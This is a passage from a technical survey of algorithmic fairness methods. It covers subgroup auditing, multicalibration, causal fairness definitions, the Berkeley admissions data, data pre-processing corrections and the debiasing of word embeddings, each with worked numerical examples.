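Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because 18 yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. Nor can an auditor demand parity for every conceivable set of people, since any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule about protected attributes can define. For each one they require

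(group's share of the population) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

For black women the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, a severe violation. Multiplying by the group's share prevents false alarms from tiny samples but weakens the protection of small minorities. If a model approves half the population and nobody from a group that makes up 1% of it, the product is 0.005. The same definition works for false positive rates if the auditor counts only people with Y = 0.

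Their main theoretical result is that finding an unfair subgroup is equivalent to the known learning problem of predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the table, guessing from race alone or from sex alone is right half the time, no better than chance. Guessing "approved" for black men and "refused" for everyone else is right for 300 of the 400 people, which shows that the model treats black men differently as a group. The auditor needs only the protected attributes and the decisions (plus the outcomes, for error rates), so a company could keep its other data secret.

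The learning problem, called weak agnostic learning, is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules. Because auditing is equivalent to it, no fast audit can be guaranteed to find every violation. In practice, standard learning methods often solve such problems on real data, so an auditor can use them to search for groups that the model treats unfairly. Finding such a group proves that the model is unfair, but the model may still be unfair if the search finds none.

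Kearns and colleagues also train models through a game in which an "auditor" program looks for the worst-treated subgroup and a "learner" program adjusts to it. On a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, they approximately equalized false positive rates across a large class of subgroups while keeping the predictions useful. A 2019 follow-up found that common correction methods frequently satisfy fairness criteria for single attributes but substantially violate them for combinations, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which therefore recommends auditing combinations as well as the usual groups.

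### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to calibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They start with a collection of groups that simple computations can identify from any of the features, not just the protected ones. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in the collection.

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
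2. Divide the scores into narrow bands. For each group and each band, find the members of the group whose scores lie in the band, and skip the set if it is too small.
3. Compare the set's average score with an estimate of the share who turn out positive.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance allows, add the difference to the score of everyone in the set, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing, then give everyone in a band the band's average score.

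The redlining example shows why repeated passes matter. Suppose the groups are northerners, southerners and northerners with steady jobs. The first pass sets northerners' scores to 0.6 and southerners' to 0.8, which are the scores the redlining bank used. It then raises the scores of northerners with steady jobs to 0.9. The northerners still at 0.6 are those without steady jobs. Only 30% of them would repay, so the second pass lowers their scores to 0.3. A bank with a threshold of 0.7 would now lend to the northerners with steady jobs, whom it used to refuse.

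The process must end because every correction brings the scores closer, in total squared distance, to the true probabilities. The maximum number of corrections depends on the tolerance, the width of the bands and the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of groups. Because each check depends on earlier corrections, the algorithm could fit chance patterns in its data. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from differential privacy and reveal an estimate to the algorithm only when its current score is clearly wrong. The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and reducing it is again a problem of weak agnostic learning.

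Multicalibration conflicts less with accuracy than equal error rates do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of existing models, some multicalibrated score has an average squared error less than 6α above that of the best model, where α is the tolerance. This bound is informative only when α is small. At α = 0.1 it allows an excess error of up to 0.6, while giving everyone a score of 0.5 produces a squared error of at most 0.25.

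They illustrate the difference between the two approaches with Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equalizing error rates could understate the risk for Ashkenazi patients. Multicalibration would instead require a genetics company's predictions to be accurate both within the Ashkenazi population and outside it, without relying on ancestry alone. However, multicalibration cannot correct biased labels or supply missing data. If the bank never recorded who had a steady job, the algorithm would still predict 0.6 for everyone in the north.

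Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, used multicalibration's approach to reduce the need for a complete similarity metric. A panel of experts gives distances for only a random sample of pairs. The fairness condition applies to averages over many overlapping sets of pairs, such as pairs of qualified applicants from two different groups. In each set, the average gap between two people's scores can be at most their average distance plus a small tolerance. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03, then for at least three-quarters of its pairs the gap in scores is at most 0.2 more than the distance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The condition doesn't guarantee this limit for the remaining quarter.

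## Definitions that use causes

The group criteria, including the versions for overlapping subgroups, depend on counts of people by group, prediction and outcome. In the paper that proposed equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues also showed that these counts can be identical in two situations that most people would judge differently. Their proof uses continuous scores. In a smaller invented example that works the same way, a bank scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

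| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.94 | 640 of 680 repay | nobody |
| Score 0.50 | 160 of 320 repay | 160 of 320 repay |
| Score 0.06 | nobody | 40 of 680 repay |

Suppose the bank knows each applicant's payment history and group. In both groups, 80% of the people who will repay have a good history, as do 20% of those who won't. But 80% of group 1 will repay, compared with 20% of group 2, so the most accurate score depends on group as well as history. Someone with a good history scores 0.94 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2. Hardt and colleagues liken this difference in treatment to profiling.

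Now suppose the bank looks only at wealth. In both groups, 94% of rich applicants repay, as do 50% of those in the middle and 6% of the poor. Group 1 has 680 rich members and 320 in the middle, while group 2 has 320 in the middle and 680 poor. The most accurate score ignores group membership and gives equally wealthy people the same number, and it produces the same table.

Any test that uses only the table must therefore pass both scores or fail both. A correction based only on the table must also treat both scores the same way. The bank can satisfy equalized odds by approving the people in group 1 who score 0.94 and the people in group 2 who score 0.50. If the scores come from payment histories, this rule approves everyone with a good history, but if they come from wealth, it approves people of middling wealth in group 2 and refuses equally wealthy people in group 1.

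In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved that statistics of this kind cannot always determine whether a protected attribute influences a prediction in an unacceptable way. Two such causal explanations produce exactly the same statistics only through a numerical coincidence, which analysts often assume does not occur. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that these coincidences arise naturally when someone designs a score.

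### Admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate school, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the gap in *Science* in 1975. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments.

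| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four departments and at a slightly lower rate in two. The overall rates differ so much because 51% of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which were the easiest to get into. If both sexes had spread their applications in the same way, the rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. That reversal comes almost entirely from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without department A, both rates would be 33%.

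Judea Pearl, whose work on causality underlies most of the definitions below, asked in a UCLA lecture slide why the figures should be broken down by department rather than by some other variable. The answer depends on why women applied where they did. If they preferred fields that happened to be crowded, it is right to compare the departmental rates. If schools had steered girls away from mathematics, or the university had given the fewest places to the fields women chose, that comparison would miss part of the unfairness. Bickel and colleagues suspected that the gap began at earlier stages of education.

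The departmental rates don't prove that the committees ignored sex, either, because unrecorded factors such as academic preparation may have influenced both where people applied and whether they got in. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) built a statistical test for such cases in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, using inequalities that Pearl derived in 1995. For each department, the test takes the share of all male applicants and the share of all female applicants that the department admitted, and adds the larger of these to the larger of the two corresponding shares for rejections. If sex mattered only through the choice of department, no department would admit a person as a man and reject the same person as a woman, so this sum could not exceed 1. The largest sum for the departments in the table is 0.32 (department C), so the figures are consistent with committees that ignored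 sex. Because 0.32 is so far below the limit, they would also be consistent with a good deal of discrimination.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the Berkeley admissions example, one arrow runs from sex to department, one from department to admission, and perhaps one directly from sex to admission. A full causal model adds an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors, written U, that nothing else in the model affects.

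An analyst represents an intervention by replacing one equation with a fixed value, such as "department = C", and working out the consequences. This isn't the same as looking at the people who chose department C, who may differ from other applicants in many ways. A counterfactual is what would happen to one person under an intervention, with their background factors unchanged, such as whether a woman whom Berkeley rejected would have been admitted as a man.

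### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if a person would have received it with the same probability as a member of another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other possible value a′ of the protected attribute. The subscript A←a′ marks an intervention that sets A to a′, and the conditions X = x and A = a describe the actual person.

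One of their examples concerns a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red, X, is U + 2A, where U is aggressiveness and A = 1 for that race. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 7, the calculation has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what is known. Here U = 7 − 2 = 5.
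2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: work out everything that follows. X would have been 5.

A premium of $100 per point of X is unfair, although it doesn't use race, because this driver pays $700 and would have paid $500 if A had been 0. A premium of $100 × (X − 2A) is $500 whether A is 1 or 0, but the insurer needs to know the driver's race to calculate it. Under this second formula, drivers with the same X may pay different amounts. Someone with A = 0 and X = 7 is more aggressive than this driver, and pays $700. In most applications U is uncertain, so abduction gives a range of likely values for it.

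Any prediction that uses only variables unaffected by A is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues conclude that if past injustice has made group membership a cause of the outcome Y, even a perfect forecast of Y is unfair. In their view, the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity then no longer matters, because decisions shouldn't rest on Y. A lender that followed this advice would knowingly use inaccurate estimates of how many people in each group will repay.

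They tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting each student's average grade in the first year.

| Model | What it uses | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Entrance test, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Entrance test, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | The part of the test score and grades that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
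| Fair K | An estimate of "knowledge", a hidden cause of grades and test scores that race and sex do not affect | 0.929 |

The errors of the two fair models were 5% and 6% larger than those of the full model. Kusner and colleagues then assumed the "knowledge" model was true and used it to generate versions of the same students with a different race or sex. The predictions of the full and unaware models changed with race but hardly at all with sex, because sex had little effect on grades or test scores in the fitted model. The experiment shows how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair if the causal model is right, but it cannot confirm that assumption.

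*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) used these data again to test a method that adjusts an existing model's predictions. For black and white students only, the method's error was 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K. These errors are not comparable with the 2017 results because the set-up differs. The new method's fairness guarantee also depends on a valid causal model.

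### Forbidding only some paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute, including effects that many people accept. Kilbertus and colleagues offer two weaker definitions that start from opposite presumptions.

"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" (2017) describes a skeptic's view, in which every path of arrows from the protected attribute A to a prediction is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction with any other path from A shows unresolved discrimination. If no variable counts as resolving, ruling out unresolved discrimination resembles statistical parity, but in causal terms. If only the true outcome counts, it resembles equalized odds.

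The benevolent view is that a path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name or a neighbourhood. A score R shows no proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy P would not change the distribution of scores:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

Suppose that living in a certain neighbourhood lowers anyone's credit rating by ten points. A lender that ignores addresses still penalizes the residents through their ratings. Adding ten points to those ratings removes the proxy's effect. The right correction may differ from the observed gap between neighbourhoods. If the residents' ratings are 15 points lower on average, but five of those points arise because many residents belong to a group that is poorer for other reasons, adding 15 points would correct for more than the neighbourhood's effect. "Proxy discrimination" has other meanings too. *What is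 Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causes or intentions, and concludes that no single one is clearly correct.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, let the analyst judge each path separately. They treat discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along forbidden paths, which is now known as path-specific fairness. When only the direct path is forbidden, the condition is

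E[Ŷ(a′, M(a))] = E[Ŷ(a, M(a))],

where M(a) is the value that an intermediate variable, such as qualifications, would have if A were a. In hiring, this compares a woman's chance with the chance she would have if the employer took her for a man and her qualifications stayed the same. Which paths to forbid depends on the job. Nabi and Shpitser would let a construction firm use a strength test on which men do better, but would not let it hold a woman's children against her. For an accounting job, the strength test would be unacceptable as well.

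Nabi and Shpitser applied the method to the COMPAS data, forbidding the direct path from race to predicted reoffending and allowing the path through prior convictions. In the ordinary model, being black rather than white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Forcing this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while deleting race reduced it to 64.0%. The result depends heavily on treating convictions as legitimate, which they assumed only for illustration. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the allowed path carries much of the bias that critics of COMPAS object to.

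The definitions can lead to different conclusions about whether Berkeley's admissions were fair, even when everyone accepts the same causal graph. This can happen if the committees ignored sex, and sex affected admission only through applicants' choice of department.

| Definition | Is the process fair? |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | No, because some women would have applied to an easier department as men |
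| No unresolved discrimination | Yes if department is a resolving variable, otherwise no |
| No proxy discrimination | No if department is a proxy for sex, otherwise yes |
| Path-specific fairness | Yes if the path through department is allowed, otherwise no |

Counterfactual fairness would give each woman the same chance of admission that she would have had as a man. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this for a similar university example. Under the other definitions, whoever labels the graph must decide the moral question about department choice.

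### Several models can fit the same data

Data often cannot be used to test the assumptions in a causal model. Suppose half of each group passes a test, and two models could explain this. In the first, each person has a hidden coin flip, and heads means a pass whatever the person's group. In the second, heads means a pass in group 1 and a fail in group 2, and tails means the reverse. Both models give the same pass rates, and even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not distinguish them. But changing a person's group never changes the result in the first model and always changes it in the second. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable and recommend treating the models as provisional.

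As a partial remedy, *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposes making a prediction approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. This protects people only if one of the models is close to the truth. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) offers another reply, that causal models make explicit the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness. This is an advantage in the Berkeley case, because anyone who compares admission rates by department has already assumed something about department choice, even without drawing a causal graph.

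Recent work still faces this problem. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses audits in which the analyst doesn't know the right causal graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) tested several counterfactual definitions and found racial bias, of about 25%, under only one. Coding race as Hispanic or not would have given entirely different results. *CAFP* avoids causal models by running a trained model with each value of A and averaging the predictions. This removes A's direct influence but leaves the other features unchanged, so the driver who prefers red cars would still be penalised for it.

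### What would it mean to change someone's race?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question whether race or sex can be changed in isolation. A black applicant's white counterpart might have the same parents, school and neighbourhood, or might have grown up somewhere else. Each choice gives the counterpart different features and so can change whether the same model is judged fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) therefore recommends that analysts state what they take race to be and what they hold fixed.

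Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers already change the names on job applications to alter the race an employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies such as names for much the same reason. These replies work well for the direct path, where the question is how an employer reacts to a name, but less well for counterfactual fairness, which also requires estimating how race has shaped a person's schooling and grades. Experiments with names can't provide that estimate. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes counterfactuals that don't involve an intervention on race, and finds on the law school data that the choice of counterfactual can affect which model to use.

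### Rules that nobody would choose

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal definitions of fairness can lead to poor policies even when the causal model is correct. They simulated a college with 100,000 applicants, whose race affected their educational opportunities and, through these, their preparation and test scores. The college valued both graduates and diversity, and counted each student admitted from the disadvantaged group as an extra quarter of a graduate. For each causal definition they tried, some other policy produced both more graduates and more diversity than the best policy that satisfied the definition.

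They proved that this happens for almost every possible population under most of the definitions, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness. The proof assumes that the people judging the policy agree on how to rank applicants within each group and differ only in how much they value diversity. All of them would then prefer the same alternative to the "fair" policy.

In the simulation, counterfactual fairness required a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. Suppose white applicants with high scores had the highest chance, 60%. If they had been black, some would have had high scores and others low ones, and fairness requires the average chance of those black counterparts to be 60% too. Because no applicant's chance exceeds 60%, every black applicant must have a chance of exactly 60%. The same argument in the other direction gives every white applicant a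 60% chance, whatever their score. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result depends on race affecting similar people by different amounts. If being black lowered every applicant's score by ten points, the college could set the bar ten points lower for black applicants and satisfy the definition. Fair Add assumes that race has a constant effect on grades and test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant effects to be rare.

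Someone who thinks that race should never affect admission, whatever the consequences, could accept fewer graduates and less diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the objection is not specific to causal definitions. They propose choosing the policy with the best expected consequences instead. This also requires causal knowledge, because a college has to estimate which applicants would graduate if admitted.

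## Changing the training data

By 2017 researchers had developed methods for correcting unfairness at three stages: in the training data (pre-processing), in the training procedure (in-processing) and in the outputs of a trained model (post-processing). Pre-processing is appealing because an institution can train any kind of model on the corrected data, using ordinary software. It also lets one organization correct the data and another train the model. For example, a regulator could correct a file of past loans and give it to lenders, without needing to see the models they build from it.

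Most of the methods from this period aim at statistical parity, or something close to it.

### Relabelling, reweighing and resampling

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, brought together methods they had been developing since 2009. Suppose a firm's file lists 50 men, of whom it hired 30, and 50 women, of whom it hired 10. The methods aim to bring both hiring rates in the file to the overall rate of 40%, which keeps the total number hired at 40. The methods use each person's sex to prepare the data, but the finished model can make predictions without it.

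Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes some of the recorded outcomes. The number to change in each group is the gap in hiring rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total number of people, here 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10. Ten rejected women are relabelled "hired" and ten hired men are relabelled "rejected". To choose them, the analyst trains a model on the original data, scores everyone, and picks the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest, because changing borderline cases should disturb the other patterns in the data least.

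Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with an example in which a firm hired four of five men and two of five women. Changing one label in each group equalizes the hiring rates. The lowest-scoring man who was hired is relabeled as rejected, and a woman is relabeled as hired. But he was the only non-native the firm hired, and she is a native. The firm had hired five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives, whereas the corrected data show all six natives hired and no non-natives. The method has removed the gap between the sexes but widened the one between ethnic groups. Kamiran and Calders don't remark on this, though they list the handling of several protected attributes among the open problems.

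Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some people count for more than others in training. Each person's weight is

P(A) × P(Y) / P(A, Y),

the share of people who would have that combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it.

| | Number in the file | Number if sex and hiring were unrelated | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
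| Women, hired | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, rejected | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, hired | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 20 out of 50, or 40%, for both sexes. A learning algorithm that minimizes average error will give a mistake about a hired woman three times as much weight as one about a hired man.

For algorithms that cannot use weights, resampling builds a new dataset with the numbers in the last column. Uniform sampling draws people at random within each of the four sets, so most of the hired women appear more than once and some of the rejected women drop out. Preferential sampling instead duplicates and deletes the borderline cases.

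The main test used American census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. A decision tree trained on the original records had a gap of 16.5 points in its predictions, and deleting sex from the records left a gap of 16.7. With preferential sampling, the gap fell to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. A formula in the paper implies that randomly changing the tree's predictions, while keeping the number of positives the same, would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points for the same reduction in the gap, so concentrating on borderline cases helped. Predicting a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time and have no gap. Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity. Reweighing and uniform sampling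 did somewhat worse.

These figures measure accuracy against the recorded outcomes, which may be prejudiced. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable in that case, but see no way to avoid it without assuming which records are wrong. The 40% target is also an assumption. If the firm judged the men properly and turned away 20 good women, the right rate is 60% for both sexes, and relabelling ten of the men as failures adds errors to the data.

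A more basic weakness is that these methods can leave a model's decisions unchanged when the other features account for the gap. Suppose the firm hired everyone with a certain certificate and nobody else, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women hold it. Reweighing changes how much each person counts, but in the weighted file every certificate holder was still hired and nobody else was. A model trained on it will hire 60% of the men and 20% of the women, as before. Relabelling doesn't help either. After ten changes in each group, 30 of the 40 certificate holders are labelled "hired", compared with 10 of the 60 other people, so a model that looks only at the certificate would still hire those who have it.

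### Repairing the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, changed the features and left the outcomes alone. They started with a test for whether a data set could lead to a violation of the four-fifths rule at all. Suppose a rule hires a share β of the women and violates the four-fifths rule, which means that it hires more than 1.25β of the men. Anyone can turn those decisions into a guess about sex, by guessing "man" for each person hired and "woman" for each person rejected. The guess is wrong for a share β of the women and for less than 1 − 1.25β of the men. The average of the two error rates, known as the balanced error rate, is therefore below

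(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

If nobody can guess sex from the features that well, no rule based on those features can violate the four-fifths rule while hiring a share β of the women. In the hiring example, β is 0.2, so the limit is 0.475. The firm's decisions give a balanced error rate of (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, well below the limit.

An auditor can run this test without seeing the firm's model, but has to find the best available way of guessing, because a poor one could make the data look safe when they are not. The test is also less useful when few women are selected. At β = 0.04 the limit is 0.495, which can rarely be distinguished from the 0.5 of a coin toss in a real data set.

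If the data fail, the repair replaces each person's value for a feature with one based on their rank within their own group. With two groups, the new value is halfway between the two groups' values at that rank.

| Rank within the group | Group 1 | Group 2 | Repaired score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Second | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Third | 60 | 50 | 55 |

The repair keeps the order within each group, and the repaired score carries no information about group. But the two applicants who scored 80 now have 70 and 85. Feldman and colleagues proved that no other common distribution would move the scores less in total, measured by the earthmover distance. They also allow a partial repair, which moves each score part of the way to its fully repaired value. Moving the scores halfway changes the two 80s to 75 and 82.5.

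On the census data, with sex as the protected attribute, a full repair lowered utility only from about 74% to 72%, where utility is 1 minus the balanced error rate in predicting income. On a German data set of 1,000 bank customers, with age as the protected attribute, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. Repairing the census data for race and sex together reduced utility by barely more than the larger of the two losses from repairing for each alone. The method needs values that can be put in order, so Feldman and colleagues had to leave out features with unordered categories.

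The institution has to know a new applicant's group to repair their score, which could count as disparate treatment. In an employment test, a full repair would closely resemble the banned practice of race-norming. Feldman and colleagues cite a precedent that used race less directly, the University of Texas's policy of admitting the top tenth of every high school class. The policy ranked applicants within their schools, so it involved race only through the schools' different racial make-up.

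Because the method repairs each feature separately, it can leave differences between groups in how features combine. Suppose half of each group has a high mathematics score and half has a high language score. In group 1 the same people have both high scores, while in group 2 nobody has both. Each score already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. An employer who requires both scores to be high will select half of group 1 and none of group 2. Repeating the test for predictability after the repair would detect the problem, since comparing a person's two scores reveals their group, but the repair cannot fix it.

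### Learned representations

A method that works on all the features at once can handle such combinations. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) replaced each person's features with a new description that contained as little information as possible about the person's group and as much as possible about everything else. They imagined an impartial party producing the descriptions and firms using them for their own predictions.

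The description uses a small number of prototypes, which are points in the same space as people's features. A person with features x belongs to prototype k with probability

e^(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ e^(−d(x, vⱼ)),

where vₖ is the prototype's position and d is a distance, so nearby prototypes get the highest probabilities. Each prototype also has its own predicted chance of a positive outcome. If the chances for two prototypes are 0.9 and 0.2, someone who belongs to them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 gets a score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

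The algorithm minimizes a weighted sum of three losses by adjusting the prototypes, their predictions and the importance of each feature in the distance function.

- The parity loss is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to a prototype, added up over all the prototypes.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between people's features and an approximation of those features calculated from the prototypes.
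- The prediction loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to each person's actual outcome, added up over everybody.

If the parity loss is zero, the groups have equal average scores, whatever the prototypes' predictions are. Suppose two prototypes have predictions of 0.9 and 0.2, and both groups belong to them with average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Both groups then have an average score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Their selection rates can still differ. Everyone in group 1 might have probabilities of exactly 0.6 and 0.4, while 60% of group 2 belongs entirely to the first prototype and 40% entirely to the second. With a threshold of 0.7, a firm would then select nobody from group 1 and 60% of group 2. The firm could avoid this by using each person's probabilities to assign them to a single prototype at random, but chance would then decide some cases.

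Zemel and colleagues tested the method on the German and census data and on the records of 147,473 patients. The gaps in average scores were very small and accuracy stayed fairly high. Overall, the method did better than a version of relabelling and a method that penalizes unfairness during training. On the census data, men's and women's average probabilities for any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. To check that a representation could serve a second purpose, they used one trained for predicting income to predict age. Compared with using the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between men and women fell by more than 97%.

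### A limit on how far a record may move

Relabelling and learned representations can both change an individual's data a great deal. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, put an explicit limit on this. Their method replaces each person's features and outcome (X, Y) with new values (X′, Y′), chosen at random from probabilities that depend on the original values and the person's group. It picks those probabilities to keep the overall distribution of the data as close as possible to the original, under two conditions:

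|P(Y′ = y | A = a) / P(Y′ = y | A = b) − 1| ≤ ε for all groups a and b and both outcomes y, and

E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | A = a, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c for every kind of person.

The first condition keeps the groups' outcome rates within a chosen ratio of each other. In the second, δ is a penalty for changing a record, and c limits the average penalty. Without the second condition, a trivial solution would be to give each person the record of a randomly chosen member of the population. The overall data would look the same and the groups would have equal outcome rates, but no one's record would describe them. With suitable measures of distance the problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution.

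Calmon and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS data. They set a prohibitive penalty for changing a non-reoffender into a reoffender, or for moving a person's age or number of earlier crimes by more than one category, and small penalties for smaller changes. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the recorded reoffending rates changed as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
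| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The highest rate is now 1.1 times the lowest, as the first condition requires. To achieve this, the method had to relabel about a third of the black men who had reoffended as not having reoffended. The two conditions can also conflict. When Calmon and colleagues halved c to 0.25, they found no solution for ε below about 0.2.

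The conference version of the paper, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, compared models trained on the altered data with Zemel and colleagues' method. On the COMPAS data, the optimized method brought the ratio between groups close to its target but lost more accuracy than the older method. On the census data, the older method with its recommended settings reduced the ratio only slightly. Calmon and colleagues don't claim that their method is better, since different settings would give different results. Their method offers direct control because users specify what they want through ε and c, while the weights on Zemel and colleagues' three losses have no such plain meaning.

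The method also randomizes the features of each new person before the model scores them. Two defendants of the same race with identical records could get different scores because the program randomly put one of them in an older age category. A data analyst may accept this in exchange for parity, but it would be hard to justify to a defendant.

### Removing gender from word vectors

Correcting word embeddings requires a different method because they have no outcomes to relabel or people to reweigh. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding that was trained on Google News articles and represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. They automatically generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and asked ten people to rate each one. At least half the raters found a gender stereotype in 29 of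 them, such as the pairing of *nurse* with *surgeon*.

Their main correction has three steps.

1. Find the gender direction. Take ten pairs such as *she* and *he* or *woman* and *man*, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the single direction that accounts for most of these differences.
2. Neutralize. For every word that should have nothing to do with gender, such as *nurse*, remove the part of its vector that lies along this direction and rescale the rest to length 1.
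3. Equalize. Adjust pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that they differ only along the gender direction. A neutral word such as *babysit* is then equally close to both.

The third step can remove real differences in meaning. For example, "grandfather" has a sense that "grandmother" lacks, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offer a softer version that preserves more of the original vectors. In their tests, the correction significantly reduced stereotypes in the analogies, and the embedding remained useful for standard tasks.

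Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remains after the correction, because words with the same stereotype stay close together. The correction makes *nurse* equally close to *he* and *she*, but it hardly changes how close *nurse* is to *receptionist*. Suppose three numbers represent each word, and the first measures gender. If *nurse* is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and *receptionist* is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), their cosine similarity is 0.97. Neutralizing turns them into (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.96.

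Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased towards each gender in the original embedding and had a program sort them into two clusters using only the corrected vectors. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the gender associated with 4,000 others.

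| Embedding | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| A later method that separates out gender during training | 98.7% | 96.5% |

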